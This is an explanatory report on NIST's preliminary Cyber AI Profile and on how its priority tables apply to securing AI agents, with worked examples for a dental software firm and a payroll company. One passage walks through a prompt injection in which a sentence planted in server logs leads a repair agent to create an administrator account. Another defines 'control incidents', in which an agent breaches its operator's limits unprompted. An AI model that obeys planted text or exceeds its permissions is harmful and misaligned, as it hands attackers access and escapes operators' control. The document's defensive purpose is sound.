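# NIST's Cyber AI Profile and the securing of AI agents

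## What NIST published and where the draft stands

The Cyber AI Profile is a voluntary guide to managing the cybersecurity risks that come with artificial intelligence (AI). The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a preliminary draft (NIST IR 8596) on 16 December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026. The draft covers nearly every kind of AI, from search engines to chatbots, including AI agents, which can run code or change a company's servers without a person approving each step. A general guide is hardest to apply to agents, because an agent that goes wrong can take a wrong action rather than only write something wrong, as a chatbot would.

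### NIST and its Cybersecurity Framework

NIST is part of the US Department of Commerce. It develops measurement methods, standards and guidelines, but it is not a regulator and cannot license a product or fine a company for ignoring its advice. Its guidelines are voluntary for private organisations, although other bodies can make them binding by writing them into a rule or contract. Readers sometimes overlook this. When NIST (2026) announced a revised guide for semiconductor manufacturers on 2 December, one of the three significant changes it listed was a clarification of the guide's "voluntary and non-regulatory nature".

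The Cyber AI Profile builds on the Cybersecurity Framework (CSF), whose current version, 2.0, dates from 2024. The CSF lists the results that a well-defended organisation should achieve. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), another NIST draft, gives the CSF's six top-level Functions as Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. Govern covers who answers for security and how much risk the organisation will accept, and Witte treats it as central to the other five. Identify means knowing what the organisation has and what could go wrong with it. The other four follow the course of an attack, from trying to prevent it to repairing the damage.

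The Functions divide into Categories, and the Categories into 106 Subcategories, each of which states a single outcome. For example, one Subcategory in Identify's Asset Management Category is that the organisation keeps an inventory of the software, services and systems it manages. The organisation decides how to keep the inventory. A spreadsheet may be enough for a small firm, while a bank will probably want a tool that scans its network.

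Few organisations can give equal attention to all 106 outcomes, and a chip factory's priorities differ from a hospital's. NIST addresses this with Community Profiles, which adapt the CSF to one sector, technology or threat by showing which outcomes matter most there and what is particular about achieving them. The semiconductor guide is one of these. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), written by NIST and its contractor MITRE, attempts the same for AI. Most of the draft's hundred or so pages consist of six tables, one for each Function, that go through the CSF's outcomes as they apply to AI.

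### Agents and prompt injection

An AI agent is an AI model connected to software tools that let it act towards a goal. If a company's website stops responding, a chatbot can give an engineer a list of likely causes, while an agent built on the same model can read the server's logs, find the faulty setting, correct it and restart the server without the engineer's involvement.

The US government's definition is similar. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, describes agents as systems that take in information from an environment and "autonomously execute actions in service of a specified goal". It adds that an agent typically consists of at least one generative model plus "scaffolding", the ordinary software that gives the model its tools. Larger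 systems may contain several sub-agents and further software to coordinate them. This matters for security because the scaffolding holds the passwords and makes the changes, so it needs protecting as well as the model.

Prompt injection is text planted in what an AI system reads to make it follow an attacker's instructions. The night-time agent reads logs, which record what visitors type into the website. An attacker can therefore use the site's search box to plant a sentence in the log telling whoever repairs the server to create a new administrator account. A human engineer would recognise the sentence as an attack or a joke, but a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text, so it may follow the planted sentence. If it does, and it has permission to create accounts, the attacker gains an administrator account.

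An agent can also do harm without an attacker's instructions. NIST, NSA and CISA use the term "SI control incident" only for significant actions that breach the operator's limits and that neither the operator nor an adversary instructed. (The US government adopted "SI", for super intelligence, as its new term for AI after the draft.) By that definition, a successful prompt injection is an attack, while an agent exceeding its task on its own is a control incident. Organisations that run agents have to plan for both.

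### What the draft covers

Megas and colleagues decline to define AI. They argue that the term has meant too many things over the years and that the field moves too fast for a definition to stay useful, so they leave their guide open to the broadest sense of the word. Instead, they list eight types of system in common use as examples: large language models, generative systems, scheduling and load-balancing software, tools that predict events or spot anomalies, expert systems, data mining and recommendation, search engines, and, last, "automated and agentic systems". The techniques they count as AI range from deep neural networks to hand-written rules and A* search, a route-finding method from the 1960s.

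A footnote reproduces a definition from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a separate guide to the responsible use of AI. The framework defines an AI system as an engineered or machine-based system that, for given objectives, generates outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. But the Profile does not use this definition to limit what counts as AI. Two companies could each report that they had applied the Profile to all their AI systems, even if only one had counted its spam filter. Anyone checking such a report would need to see the list of systems it covered. This is hardly a problem for agents, which count as AI under any reading of the term.

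Much of what NIST has published around the draft is about agents, although the draft itself is not a guide to them. The agency is writing a set of control overlays for AI, COSAiS, which select and adjust safeguards from its main catalogue, and the planned use cases include single agents and groups of agents. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on AI that focuses on agentic systems, and it is taking comments until 18 December. The October practices that NIST wrote with the NSA and CISA are entirely about agents.

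The Cyber AI Profile has a much wider scope. Its examples of AI that needs protection include a restaurant's demand forecasts, an insurer's risk calculations and load balancing on a power grid. It covers agents both as a component that an organisation should secure and as a tool that some security teams are experimenting with. The profile says it will note considerations specific to one type of AI where they arise, but it focuses on what most types have in common, so a person responsible for agents has to work out how its general advice applies to a system that takes actions.

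Megas and colleagues address organisations that build AI and those that buy it, including those that get it as a feature inside another product. Part of the draft is also meant for organisations that want to withstand attackers who use AI, even if they have no AI of their own.

The Profile assumes that an organisation already has a working cybersecurity programme. It adds considerations about AI to that programme and does not replace existing frameworks. An organisation that has no reliable backups, or doesn't know who can log in to its servers, should begin with the CSF, because much of the Profile's advice on AI presupposes that such problems have been dealt with. The Profile covers only cybersecurity, so it addresses whether an outsider can tamper with an insurer's model, while the AI Risk Management Framework addresses whether that model treats customers fairly.

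### Secure, Defend and Thwart

The draft has three Focus Areas. Secure covers protecting an organisation's own AI systems, along with their suppliers and the data and other systems they rely on. Defend covers using AI in cyber defence, for instance to pick out the real threats among many alerts, and the risks of doing so. Thwart covers withstanding attacks that use AI, such as convincing fraudulent emails written by a language model.

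Megas and colleagues hold that each Focus Area enables the other two, and most of the links they describe involve Secure. AI-based defences find and react to threats better when the AI systems themselves are well protected. The basic practices under Secure also support the resilience needed under Thwart. What an organisation learns under Thwart about attackers' use of AI should in turn shape how it protects its own systems.

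A single agent can fall under all three Focus Areas. Suppose a security team runs an agent that reads incoming alerts and disconnects any computer that looks infected. Defend applies because the team is using AI for defence. Secure applies because the agent is itself an AI system, and an attacker who gained control of it could disconnect healthy machines or leave infected ones alone. Thwart also applies if the attacker uses AI to generate thousands of variations on a prompt injection until one works. An organisation that assigned each Focus Area to a separate department, with nobody looking across them, could easily miss this overlap.

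### From concept paper to comment review

NIST began in public with a concept paper in February 2025 and has since alternated between publishing text and gathering reactions to it.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Concept paper |
| 3 April 2025 | First public workshop |
| August and September 2025 | Three working sessions, one on each Focus Area |
| 16 December 2025 | Preliminary draft |
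| 14 January 2026 | Second workshop |
| 30 January 2026 | Close of comments |
| 28 April 2026 | Working session on updates to the Profile's elements and contents |
| 5 May 2026 | Working session on extending the technical content |
| 12 May 2026 | Working session on usability |

More than 6,500 people had joined the project's "community of interest" by the time the draft came out, according to NIST's news release, but that figure does not show how many contributed to the text. The January workshop, which NIST advertised in *Comment & Save the Date Now!*, covered the draft's general outcomes and the control overlays' specific safeguards on the same day.

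NIST ordinarily publishes an initial public draft, takes comments and then moves towards a final version. In this case it added an earlier stage, the preliminary draft, to test the direction of the work before writing the fuller draft. The December text is unfinished in places. The glossary is an empty appendix, and the search for supporting references was still under way. NIST also asked reviewers whether the three Focus Areas should appear side by side, so the layout could change along with the content.

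NIST has not yet published the initial public draft. The project page, NIST's *Cyber AI Profile*, still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments" on 14 November 2026, more than nine months after the comment period closed, and NIST had released nothing newer by early December. The spring sessions produced proposals for revising the text, but the December 2025 version remains the current one. The wait may be long. The semiconductor guide reached its initial public draft in February 2025 and its second public draft only in December 2026, with more working sessions still to follow. This is only one case, and AI may get priority, but an organisation that waits for the final Profile before securing its agents could be waiting well into 2027 or beyond.

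In the meantime, people can use the preliminary draft if they make clear which version they mean. A supplier that advertises "alignment with the Cyber AI Profile" in late 2026 can only mean the preliminary draft, which NIST intends to revise. Under a standard notice at the front of the draft, existing requirements and guidelines stay in force for federal agencies until NIST completes the publications it is developing.

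### From "AI" to "super intelligence"

The Cyber AI Profile now appears on NIST's website as the Cyber SI Profile. The new name follows from an executive order that President Donald Trump signed on 29 September 2026, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which directs federal departments and agencies to write "super intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". NIST's general page on AI, which dates from 2017, also has a new title, NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), and staff last edited it on 30 September, the day after the order.

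The new name did not change the project's scope. The lawyer Jennifer Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* that the order takes its definition of super intelligence from the existing definition of AI in federal law, so for now the two terms cover the same technologies. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes that definition, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for a given set of human-defined objectives. It does not require the system to be especially intelligent. The project page lists the same three areas of work as before, with "SI" in place of "AI", and also applies the new name to the April and May working sessions, which took place months before the order. The draft keeps its old title and wording because, according to Dickey, the order does not require agencies to rewrite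 existing documents.

Megas and colleagues chose to leave AI undefined, whereas "SI" in a new federal document carries the statutory definition. If the next draft uses the new term, NIST will have to decide whether it still means AI in the broadest sense. The difference might affect a marginal case, such as an old rule-based program, but is very unlikely to affect an agent.

The definition could also change. Dickey notes that the order gave the president's science and technology adviser 60 days, which ran out in late November, to propose legislative language on a federal definition of super intelligence and on possible changes to laws that now refer to AI. Congress may not agree. Giella reports that Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, expects lawmakers to reserve the term for models at or near superintelligence in the usual sense.

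The main source of confusion is that AI researchers and companies generally use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical intellect beyond that of any human. An "SI agent" in a NIST document of October 2026 is an AI agent, and a security manager would be mistaken to set the document aside as speculation about the future. Usage varies within the government. Giella found both terms on the websites of the State Department and the Department of Energy, and California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep writing "artificial intelligence". Most contracts, state laws and company policies also use "artificial intelligence". Anyone searching for NIST's guidance on agents should try both terms, and anyone citing the draft in a policy should give its number, NIST IR 8596, and its date.

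## How to read the Profile's tables and set priorities

Each row of the Profile's tables covers one CSF Subcategory, such as keeping backups, and gives what Megas and colleagues think AI changes about it. They also rate how soon an organisation should address that Subcategory. NIST has since proposed dropping the ratings and rewording the most common phrase in the tables, so anyone who uses the December draft needs to know what the ratings and the phrase mean and how far to rely on them.

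### What each column contains

The left-hand column gives the Subcategory's code and its wording in the CSF. In GV.OC-03, "GV" stands for Govern, "OC" for the Category Organizational Context, and "03" for one outcome within that Category. The numbers have gaps (PR.DS-10 follows PR.DS-02), but no rows are missing.

The next column lists general considerations, which are points about AI that apply to more than one Focus Area. In many rows it contains only a note that there are none. Secure, Defend and Thwart then each have a column with a proposed priority, sample considerations (things to do or watch for) and references. The Defend column can also list sample opportunities, which are ways a security team might use AI to achieve the outcome. In the row on log records, PR.PS-04, one opportunity is to have AI scan the logs for unusual events, and one consideration is to have people confirm what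 it finds.

The proposed priority is a number from 1 to 3:

- **1 (High)** marks the outcomes most critical to the Focus Area, which an organisation should usually address first, as far as its resources allow.
- **2 (Moderate)** marks the outcomes to address after those.
- **3 (Foundational)** marks outcomes that are generally important but may be less urgent.

Megas and colleagues add that "Foundational" does not mean low priority and that organisations should consider every Subcategory. The numbers don't indicate how hard an outcome is to achieve.

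Where the Profile identifies nothing specific to AI, the cell usually contains the phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply". A cell with this phrase can still have a high rating. For example, the Profile gives GV.SC-07, on supplier risks, a 1 under Secure because those risks remain extremely important, even though the methods of handling them stay largely the same with AI.

The references are the least finished part, and many Thwart cells have only a note that references are still to come. Those in the general column are mostly controls from SP 800-53, NIST's main catalogue of safeguards. NIST copied them from an existing list that matches controls to the CSF and did not choose them with AI in mind. The other columns refer to sources on AI security, including MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI (ATLAS) and a framework from the software company Databricks, which appears as "DASF" and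 an item number.

### Three rows from the Govern table

| Subcategory | Secure | Defend | Thwart |
|---|---|---|---|
| GV.OC-03: legal, regulatory and contractual duties | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| GV.OC-04: services that outsiders depend on | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| GV.RM-02: how much risk the organisation accepts | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Under GV.OC-03, an organisation should understand and manage its legal duties on cybersecurity, including privacy. The general considerations are that AI rules are changing quickly, that organisations need a way to keep up, and that compliance will require human oversight. The row has a 3 under Secure, with a remark that the law on matters such as privacy, copyright and AI training is still evolving. It has a 1 under Defend, where the opportunity is to use AI to summarise legal requirements, speed up policy writing and correct breaches of the rules as they occur. The considerations there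 are that defensive tools must handle logs and sensitive data lawfully, and that audits of AI should cover matters such as whether anyone can explain its decisions. The row has a 3 under Thwart, with the stock phrase, presumably because a company's legal duties are much the same whether or not its attacker used AI.

GV.OC-04 concerns the services that customers and other outsiders rely on. It has a priority of 1 under Secure because people can't use an AI system well unless they know what it is for, how it makes decisions, when it makes mistakes and what to do about them. It also has a 1 under Defend, because organisations should understand and explain how far those services depend on AI-based defences. Under Thwart it again has a 3, with the stock phrase.

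In GV.RM-02, the organisation sets out how much risk it will accept. The Secure and Defend cells both have a 2 and give the same advice: add AI-specific risks to the existing statement and update it regularly. The Thwart cell has a 1, but its only explanation is that new recommendations on risk tolerance "may be needed" as attacks with AI emerge. A better reason would be that a company can decide how much AI it adopts but not how much its attackers use. The draft doesn't give this reason. Many other rows also contain useful considerations but no explanation for the number chosen.

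### How the ratings are distributed

A tally of all six tables gives the following figures. Each cell shows the number of 1s, 2s and 3s, in that order.

| Function | Rows | Secure | Defend | Thwart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | 31 | 6 / 10 / 15 | 8 / 13 / 10 | 3 / 10 / 18 |
| Identify | 21 | 6 / 7 / 8 | 5 / 7 / 9 | 6 / 9 / 6 |
| Protect | 22 | 7 / 7 / 8 | 7 / 11 / 4 | 9 / 8 / 5 |
| Detect | 11 | 2 / 3 / 6 | 4 / 5 / 2 | 3 / 7 / 1 |
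| Respond | 13 | 2 / 4 / 7 | 3 / 4 / 6 | 3 / 7 / 3 |
| Recover | 8 | 0 / 2 / 6 | 1 / 3 / 4 | 0 / 3 / 5 |
| **Total** | **106** | **23 / 33 / 50** | **28 / 43 / 35** | **24 / 44 / 38** |

An organisation that only wants to secure its own AI therefore has 23 rows to start with. One that takes on all three Focus Areas has 48 rows with a 1 in at least one column, which is nearly half of the CSF and too many for a good shortlist. Only six rows have a 1 in every column. Three of them concern risk assessment (finding vulnerabilities, identifying threats and judging their likely impact), and the others cover general staff training, log records and finding the root cause of an incident. An organisation that can't decide between Focus Areas could sensibly start with these six.

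Only one of Recover's 24 ratings is a 1, but recovery still matters. The draft notes that recovering from an attack on an AI system can, at worst, mean retraining the model completely.

### Turning rows into a plan

In an appendix, Megas and colleagues suggest using the tables with two documents from the CSF's planning method. A Current Profile records which outcomes an organisation achieves now, and a Target Profile records which it wants to achieve. Comparing the two shows the gaps. Each organisation writes these two profiles for itself, and can draw on the Cyber AI Profile, a Community Profile that anyone can use, when writing them. The work has five steps: set the scope, record the current state, choose targets, list the gaps and decide the order of the work.

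Suppose a firm of thirty people sells appointment-booking software to dental practices and runs an agent that repairs its servers at night. It limits the scope to that agent, the logs it reads and the company that supplies its model. It also decides to start with Secure, since the draft allows organisations to take one Focus Area at a time. It then goes through the rows and writes down what it does now, with some evidence for each entry, and what it wants to be doing in a year. Four of its rows might look like this:

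| Subcategory | Secure rating | Current state | Target | Firm's order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GV.OC-03: legal duties | 3 | A lawyer checked the contracts before the firm had an agent | The lawyer confirms that the model's supplier may receive patients' names from the logs | 1 |
| GV.OC-04: services outsiders depend on | 1 | Customers don't know that an agent can restart the booking service | A notice explains what the agent does, its known faults and whom to call | 2 |
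| GV.RM-02: risk tolerance | 2 | Nothing in writing | The owners agree how long an outage they would accept, and review it twice a year | 3 |
| PR.DS-11: backups | 2 | Nightly copies of customer data only | The firm also copies the agent's instructions and settings, and tests restoring them | 4 |

The firm has put the lowest-rated row first because the firm may already be breaking its contracts. The draft permits this, as Megas and colleagues expect priorities to vary with an organisation's circumstances, needs and risk tolerance, and they let organisations change the ratings or use a different scheme. The firm should write down why it departed from the rating, so that an auditor or a big customer can follow the decision.

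The ratings alone don't determine the order of work. A row rated 1 with no gap needs only upkeep, while a row rated 2 with a large gap may need months of work. An organisation has to estimate cost separately because the ratings don't measure difficulty. It also has to assign each gap a person and a deadline so that the plan is acted on. The appendix also suggests using the Profile to tell suppliers what an organisation expects, so the dental software firm could send the relevant targets to the company that supplies its model.

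Reading across a row is useful even after choosing a single Focus Area. For ID.AM-02, the inventory of software and systems, the Secure cell has the stock phrase and a warning that AI hidden inside other products can be hard to spot. The Defend cell has the practical advice to list models, keys, agents and their permissions. Such a list is as useful for a server-repair agent as for a security tool, but the firm would miss this advice if it read only the Secure column.

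### The dispute over priorities

Megas and colleagues call the rating of Subcategories "a subjective exercise" based on observations in the field and expert judgement, and they give no scoring method. Commenters found the scheme unclear. Some asked NIST to change the terms, add a level or sharpen the definitions. Others asked how NIST had arrived at the ratings and what it meant for one Subcategory to have different ratings in different Focus Areas.

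Informed opinions on priorities can differ widely. In *Feedback*, the management consultant Gideon Rasmussen (2026) proposed cutting the whole Profile to 27 entries, a selection he called subjective and one person's opinion. His entries fall under 23 Subcategories. The draft also gives 23 Subcategories a 1 under Secure, but only seven appear in both sets. For example, he put two entries under PR.DS-02, on protecting data in transit, to stop staff sending company data to public chatbots, while the draft gives that Subcategory a 3 in all three Focus Areas. The comparison is rough because Rasmussen did not sort his entries by Focus Area, but the small overlap suggests that another team of experts would have produced quite different ratings.

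The word "Foundational" is also confusing, since people normally build foundations first and the draft uses the word for its last level. Under Thwart, all 38 rows with a 3 contain the phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply", and under Secure 47 of the 50 do. In these two Focus Areas, a 3 mostly means that AI adds nothing new to the outcome, so it is a poor guide to whether the outcome can wait. Keeping software patched, PR.PS-02, has a 3 under Secure but a 1 under Thwart, where the concern is that attackers with AI will go after neglected code. A company with unpatched servers that read only the Secure column would leave patching until last.

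NIST proposed four ways forward in a paper for its working session of 28 April, NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026):

- keep the three levels, but refine their definitions and apply them consistently
- add a fourth level for work that an organisation should do before anything else
- replace the ratings with a scale (minimal, significant or substantial) of how much AI-specific considerations differ from traditional ones
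- drop the ratings and keep the rationales, considerations, opportunities and references

NIST prefers to drop the ratings, mainly because the Profile's audience is too broad for one order of priorities to suit everyone. A hospital, a shop and a power company use AI differently and answer to different regulators. An organisation may also apply a second Community Profile, such as one for its sector, and would then have to reconcile two sets of ratings. Organisations in the same sector could resolve conflicts differently and lose the common language that Community Profiles are meant to provide. NIST adds that AI priorities change fast enough to make the document outdated, and that two of its earlier technology Profiles, on satellite networks and on positioning and timing services, have no such ratings.

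It also warns that the ratings could affect budgets. Managers use documents like the Profile to justify spending, so when a manager requests money for something with the lowest rating, others may cite the Profile against the request.

Another of NIST's reasons is that it is unclear whether a Defend rating reflects the considerations, the opportunities or both. For example, the only 1 in the Recover table is in the Defend cell for RC.RP-02, which covers choosing and carrying out recovery actions. The considerations there contain only the stock phrase, so the 1 seems to rest on the opportunity, which is to have AI work out which systems to restore first. A reader could easily mistake the rating for a warning about risk, when it is closer to a suggestion to buy a tool.

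These are good reasons to distrust the current numbers, but some of them are weaker reasons for having no numbers at all. The considerations will become outdated too, and NIST doesn't propose removing those. NIST also promised priorities in the draft, whose executive summary describes the Profile as providing "prioritized cybersecurity guidelines".

A small organisation would lose the most without the ratings. A bank has staff who can weigh 106 outcomes against its own risks, and a regulator that tells it where to begin. The dental software firm has perhaps one person who deals with security among other duties. For that person, the ratings under Secure reduce 106 rows to 23, and a rating of 1 from NIST helps them ask the owners for money. If there were no ratings, the obvious shortcut would be to skip every row where the Secure cell contains the stock phrase. That would leave 48 rows, about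 twice as many, and drop the row on supplier risk, which matters a great deal to a firm that rents its model. A short list of starting points for small organisations would keep most of the benefit without requiring NIST to defend 318 ratings.

If NIST keeps the ratings, it may simplify their definitions. A middle rating would then mean that the Focus Area depends on the outcome, but less critically than on outcomes with the top rating. NIST invited written feedback until 15 May. An organisation that finds the current ratings useful should keep a copy of the December tables.

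### "Standard cybersecurity practices apply"

Megas and colleagues define this phrase to mean that they identified no considerations unique to AI for the Focus Area, and that an organisation's existing cybersecurity programme is sufficient for its AI systems. Where the row has a 1 or a 2, the cell should also explain why, but some cells don't. For example, GV.RR-03, on providing adequate resources, has a 2 under Secure followed only by the phrase.

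Rasmussen counted 151 uses of the phrase, which matches the number of cells that contain it. A recount of the tables gives 152 uses, because the Defend cell for GV.OC-01 contains the phrase twice, once under opportunities and once under considerations. Thwart has 72 of the 151 cells, Secure 58, Defend 20 and the general column one. One more Thwart cell contains the misprint "standard cybersecurity patches apply". The tables have 106 rows and four columns of guidance, so more than a third of the cells contain the phrase.

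He complained that the tables take too much work to use. He suggested merging the four columns into a single guidance field that would also include NIST's existing CSF examples. The entry on managing configurations, for instance, would list three existing examples about secure settings, followed by an AI example about configuring the software so that company data does not train commercial models. He also wanted labels to show which entries apply to organisations that only buy AI and which to those that develop it. These changes would make the Profile much quicker to use, especially for the many organisations that build no AI. But merging the columns would remove the separation between securing AI, defending with it and resisting attacks that use it, which some readers will want to keep.

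Other commenters objected to the meaning of the phrase. Many organisations already have their own "standard practice", and in regulated industries the term can include legal requirements on safety and quality, so the phrase might seem to add a second set of expectations. Some argued that it hides real differences. Attackers can steal a language model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) or manipulate it through its prompts, and these commenters thought ordinary controls do not fully deal with such risks. One suggestion was for NIST to agree minimum standards for matters such as agents' privileges and the tests a system must pass after recovery.

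NIST defends its approach by saying that stakeholders have consistently asked it to build on existing practice rather than invent a separate discipline for AI. It gives the example of encryption, where protecting a model's weights is no different from protecting any other stored data. NIST is right about encryption, but the example doesn't show that the same is true of the other 150 cells.

NIST would still prefer to change the wording to "No AI-specific cybersecurity program considerations were identified." This is an improvement because it states that NIST looked for such considerations and found none, and its meaning no longer depends on what a reader considers standard. NIST wants to keep some phrase in these cells because readers might not know how to interpret a blank.

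The definition behind the new phrase would change less. NIST's preferred version still describes the existing programme as sufficient for AI systems, adding only the qualifier "within the context of acceptable risk". NIST passed over an alternative that included a reminder for organisations to apply their safeguards to AI components, their integrations, and their "output and action channels". The alternative is better for agents, because an agent does its damage through its action channels, and a cybersecurity programme written before the organisation had agents may not cover those channels.

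Under either wording, the phrase is best read as an instruction to check that an existing practice covers the AI system. In the patching row, for example, the Secure cell contains the stock phrase, but the general column advises organisations to patch their AI frameworks and libraries too. The dental software firm may update its servers every month but never have added the agent's own software to the list of things to patch.

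## Preparing an AI agent for use: ownership, inventory, identity and permissions

Suppose a payroll company with 250 staff runs about 300 servers in a cloud provider's data centres. Two of its engineers spend most of their week installing software patches and adjusting cloud settings, such as which servers can reach the internet. The company wants an AI agent to take over most of this work. The agent would read software makers' security notices, work out which patches the servers need, install them through a command line (a text window for giving a computer orders) and edit the cloud settings. It would have its own credentials, the passwords and digital keys that systems check before letting anyone in. An outside supplier would provide the model and run it on its own machines.

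The company starts with the Secure column of the Govern, Identify and Protect tables, which cover most of what it has to do before switching the agent on. Only two Secure cells in those tables use the word "agent", those on unauthorised software (PR.PS-05) and on access to networks (PR.IR-01). Two cells in the general column also use it. Ten in the Defend column do, so the company reads that column too.

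### Who answers for the agent

GV.RR-02 covers roles and responsibilities. Its general advice is to make a human responsible for an AI system's actions, and the Secure cell adds that organisations decide who is accountable for what autonomous systems do. This guidance doesn't specify which person to choose, what powers that person needs or whether one person can answer for fifty agents. The Subcategory has a priority of only 3 under Secure, compared with 1 under Defend, although somebody has to make every later decision about the agent's access.

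The payroll company has two obvious candidates to be accountable for the agent. The engineer who sets it up will understand it best, but can't overrule a manager who wants it to work faster. The head of infrastructure has that authority, but won't look at the agent's work daily. The company makes the head of infrastructure accountable and lets whichever engineer is on call stop the agent without asking first. The head of infrastructure has to spend some time on this and also needs a budget for it, since the general advice under GV.RR-03 is that people who manage AI systems should have enough authority and money to do so.

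To check whether the choice has worked, the company can ask several people whom they would call if the agent took down the payroll site at 2 a.m. If they give different names, nobody is really accountable. Another bad sign is that whoever is available approves requests to expand the agent's access.

The new owner's first task comes from GV.OC-05, which has priority 1 under Secure. Organisations should identify which business results rely on an AI system and tell the teams concerned. The general column adds guardrails and a backup plan. In this example, the monthly pay run relies on servers that the agent will patch, so the company bars the agent from changing them in the two days before payday. An engineer also installs one batch of patches by hand each quarter so that staff can still manage without the agent.

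### What the inventory has to record

The company starts from the Defend cell's list under ID.AM-02. Other rows supply more detail, and together they give the company a record like this:

| Part of the agent | What the company records | Rows |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Supplier, exact version, date of last change | ID.AM-02, ID.AM-04 |
| Instructions and settings | The agent's standing prompt and limits, with every past version | PR.PS-01 |
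| Data | Each source the agent reads, its origin and who can write to it | ID.AM-07, GV.SC-01 |
| Tools and keys | Each command and cloud function available, and what each key unlocks | ID.AM-02 |
| Connections | Each system the agent contacts, and how to recognise its traffic | ID.AM-03 |

The need to identify who can write to each source follows from GV.SC-01, although the draft doesn't state it. Megas and colleagues count all input to an AI system as part of its supply chain, including what it reads while working. The payroll company's agent will read website logs and release notes from dozens of software makers. Any of these could carry a prompt injection, and the company can't judge the risk without a list of the sources.

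The Secure cell for ID.AM-03, on network traffic, is one of the most specific. It sorts traffic into four groups: internal traffic from people, internal traffic from ordinary automated processes, internal traffic from AI, and all external traffic. It also recommends monitoring connections to the places where organisations get models and datasets, which attackers may tamper with. The company already has scheduled scripts that contact the same servers the agent will contact. To tell their traffic apart, the company has to give the agent its own machine or account.

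An engineer could keep the inventory by hand, which takes about an hour to set up, but it will go out of date as soon as somebody gives the agent a new tool. Software that scans for keys and connections costs more and stays current, but it can't record what a connection is for. The company uses a handwritten list and compares it with the cloud provider's records each month. The list has failed if those records contain a key that isn't on it, or if the supplier announces that it is retiring a model version and nobody knows whether the agent uses it.

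The inventory then helps the company list threats under ID.RA-03, which has a 1 under Secure. NIST notes there that systems built on language models can sometimes run arbitrary code, and that organisations should include manipulation into doing so among the threats they consider. The company can find names and definitions for such attacks in NIST's November draft, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin and colleagues, 2026). NIST has also prepared a separate index of attacks on agents to accompany the draft.

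ID.RA-07 deals with changes. According to its Secure cell, even a small change to an AI system can bring risks that nobody can predict without making the change and testing the result. The payroll company can ask its supplier to keep the agent on one version of the model, or it can accept new versions as they arrive. A fixed version behaves more consistently but misses security improvements, and the supplier will eventually withdraw it. Automatic updates cause no problems until one changes how the agent handles a patch. The company would notice this if the agent treated the same test patch differently from one week to the next, with no change in the company's own records. The company chooses a fixed version and tests each new one on spare servers before moving to it.

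### What suppliers must disclose

The rows on suppliers emphasise the topic's importance but give little specific guidance. Under Secure, GV.SC-04 (knowing the suppliers) and GV.SC-05 (contract terms) contain only the stock phrase and a rationale, as GV.SC-07 does. The rationale Megas and colleagues give here is that AI makes an organisation depend more on others for data, computing power and models. The disclosure requirement is in the Defend cell for GV.SC-05, under which vendors should disclose the scope of the model and its data, and the help they will give in an incident.

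GV.SC-06, on checks before signing, goes further. Its general advice is to ensure that a supplier's training methods and input data are accessible and transparent. A payroll company with 250 staff has little chance of inspecting a large AI company's training data. It can more realistically ask for:

- results of tests in which people tried to hijack the model
- notice before the supplier changes or withdraws a version
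- a statement of how long the supplier keeps what the agent sends, and whether it trains on it
- a contact who will answer during an incident, and a promise to preserve records

The terms of service may already cover some of this, and GV.SC-10 recommends reading them to check matters such as who owns the data. A large supplier will probably offer only its standard contract, while a smaller one may negotiate but have fewer test results to show. The company could also download a model and run it on its own machines. This would keep its logs in-house and give it full control over versions, but it would have to pay for expensive hardware and staff to maintain it.

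If the company has asked for too little information from the supplier, it will learn of a new model version from the agent's odd behaviour instead of from the supplier. It can find out more easily whether it has asked for enough by calling the incident contact in advance.

### Giving the agent its own identity

Four rows deal with identity. PR.AA-01 is rated 1 under Secure, where the draft says that AI systems "may need" their own identities and that organisations must be able to trace actions to the system that took them. The advice in the general column is firmer and recommends a unique, traceable identity. The draft comes closest to a technical instruction on agents in its general advice for PR.AA-02, which is to tie each agent's identity to its credentials through cryptographic signing and mutual authentication, in which the agent and the server each prove who they are with a digital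 key.

The Secure cells for PR.AA-02, PR.AA-03 and PR.AA-04 contain only the stock phrase and a 3. If a company's standard practice is to keep permanent passwords in settings files, following the stock phrase would mean doing the same for the agent. The Defend cells are better because they recommend taking the same precautions with each agent as with a privileged user (such as an administrator), limiting its credentials to a particular context and time, and verifying that only the expected agents are running. NIST has a separate project on agents' identities.

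The payroll company has four options:

| Option | Advantage | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The agent uses an engineer's account | Ready at once | Logs blame the engineer, and the agent can do everything the engineer can |
| The agent shares a service account with existing scripts | No new account to manage | Nobody can tell the agent's changes from the scripts', or cut off one without the other |
| The agent has an account of its own | Clear records, and the company can disable it alone | Somebody has to create the account, renew its keys and close it |
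| The agent's own account issues a new key for each job | A stolen key soon stops working | More engineering, and work stops if the system that issues keys fails |

Sharing an account between an AI agent and scripts saves effort at first but makes problems harder to trace and stop later. If a firewall setting changes overnight and the log shows only the shared account's name, an engineer has to rule out every script before looking at the agent. If the agent is at fault, disabling the account also stops the nightly backups that use it. The company can test whether changes are traceable by picking ten from last week's log and trying to identify who or what made each one.

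Setting up a separate account for a single agent takes so little work that a shared one is hard to justify. The company also gives the agent keys that expire after an hour, because this agent can change production servers. Renewing keys for forty agents would be so much work that the company would have to automate it.

### Limiting what the agent can do

Least privilege means giving a user or program only the permissions that its task needs. The Cyber AI Profile applies it to agents in the general column of PR.AA-05 and in the Secure cell of PR.IR-01, which covers access to networks. It also recommends separate permission policies for AI systems, because these systems interact in complex and unpredictable ways. It doesn't describe what such a policy would contain, but the rows list controls from SP 800-53 that offer more detail.

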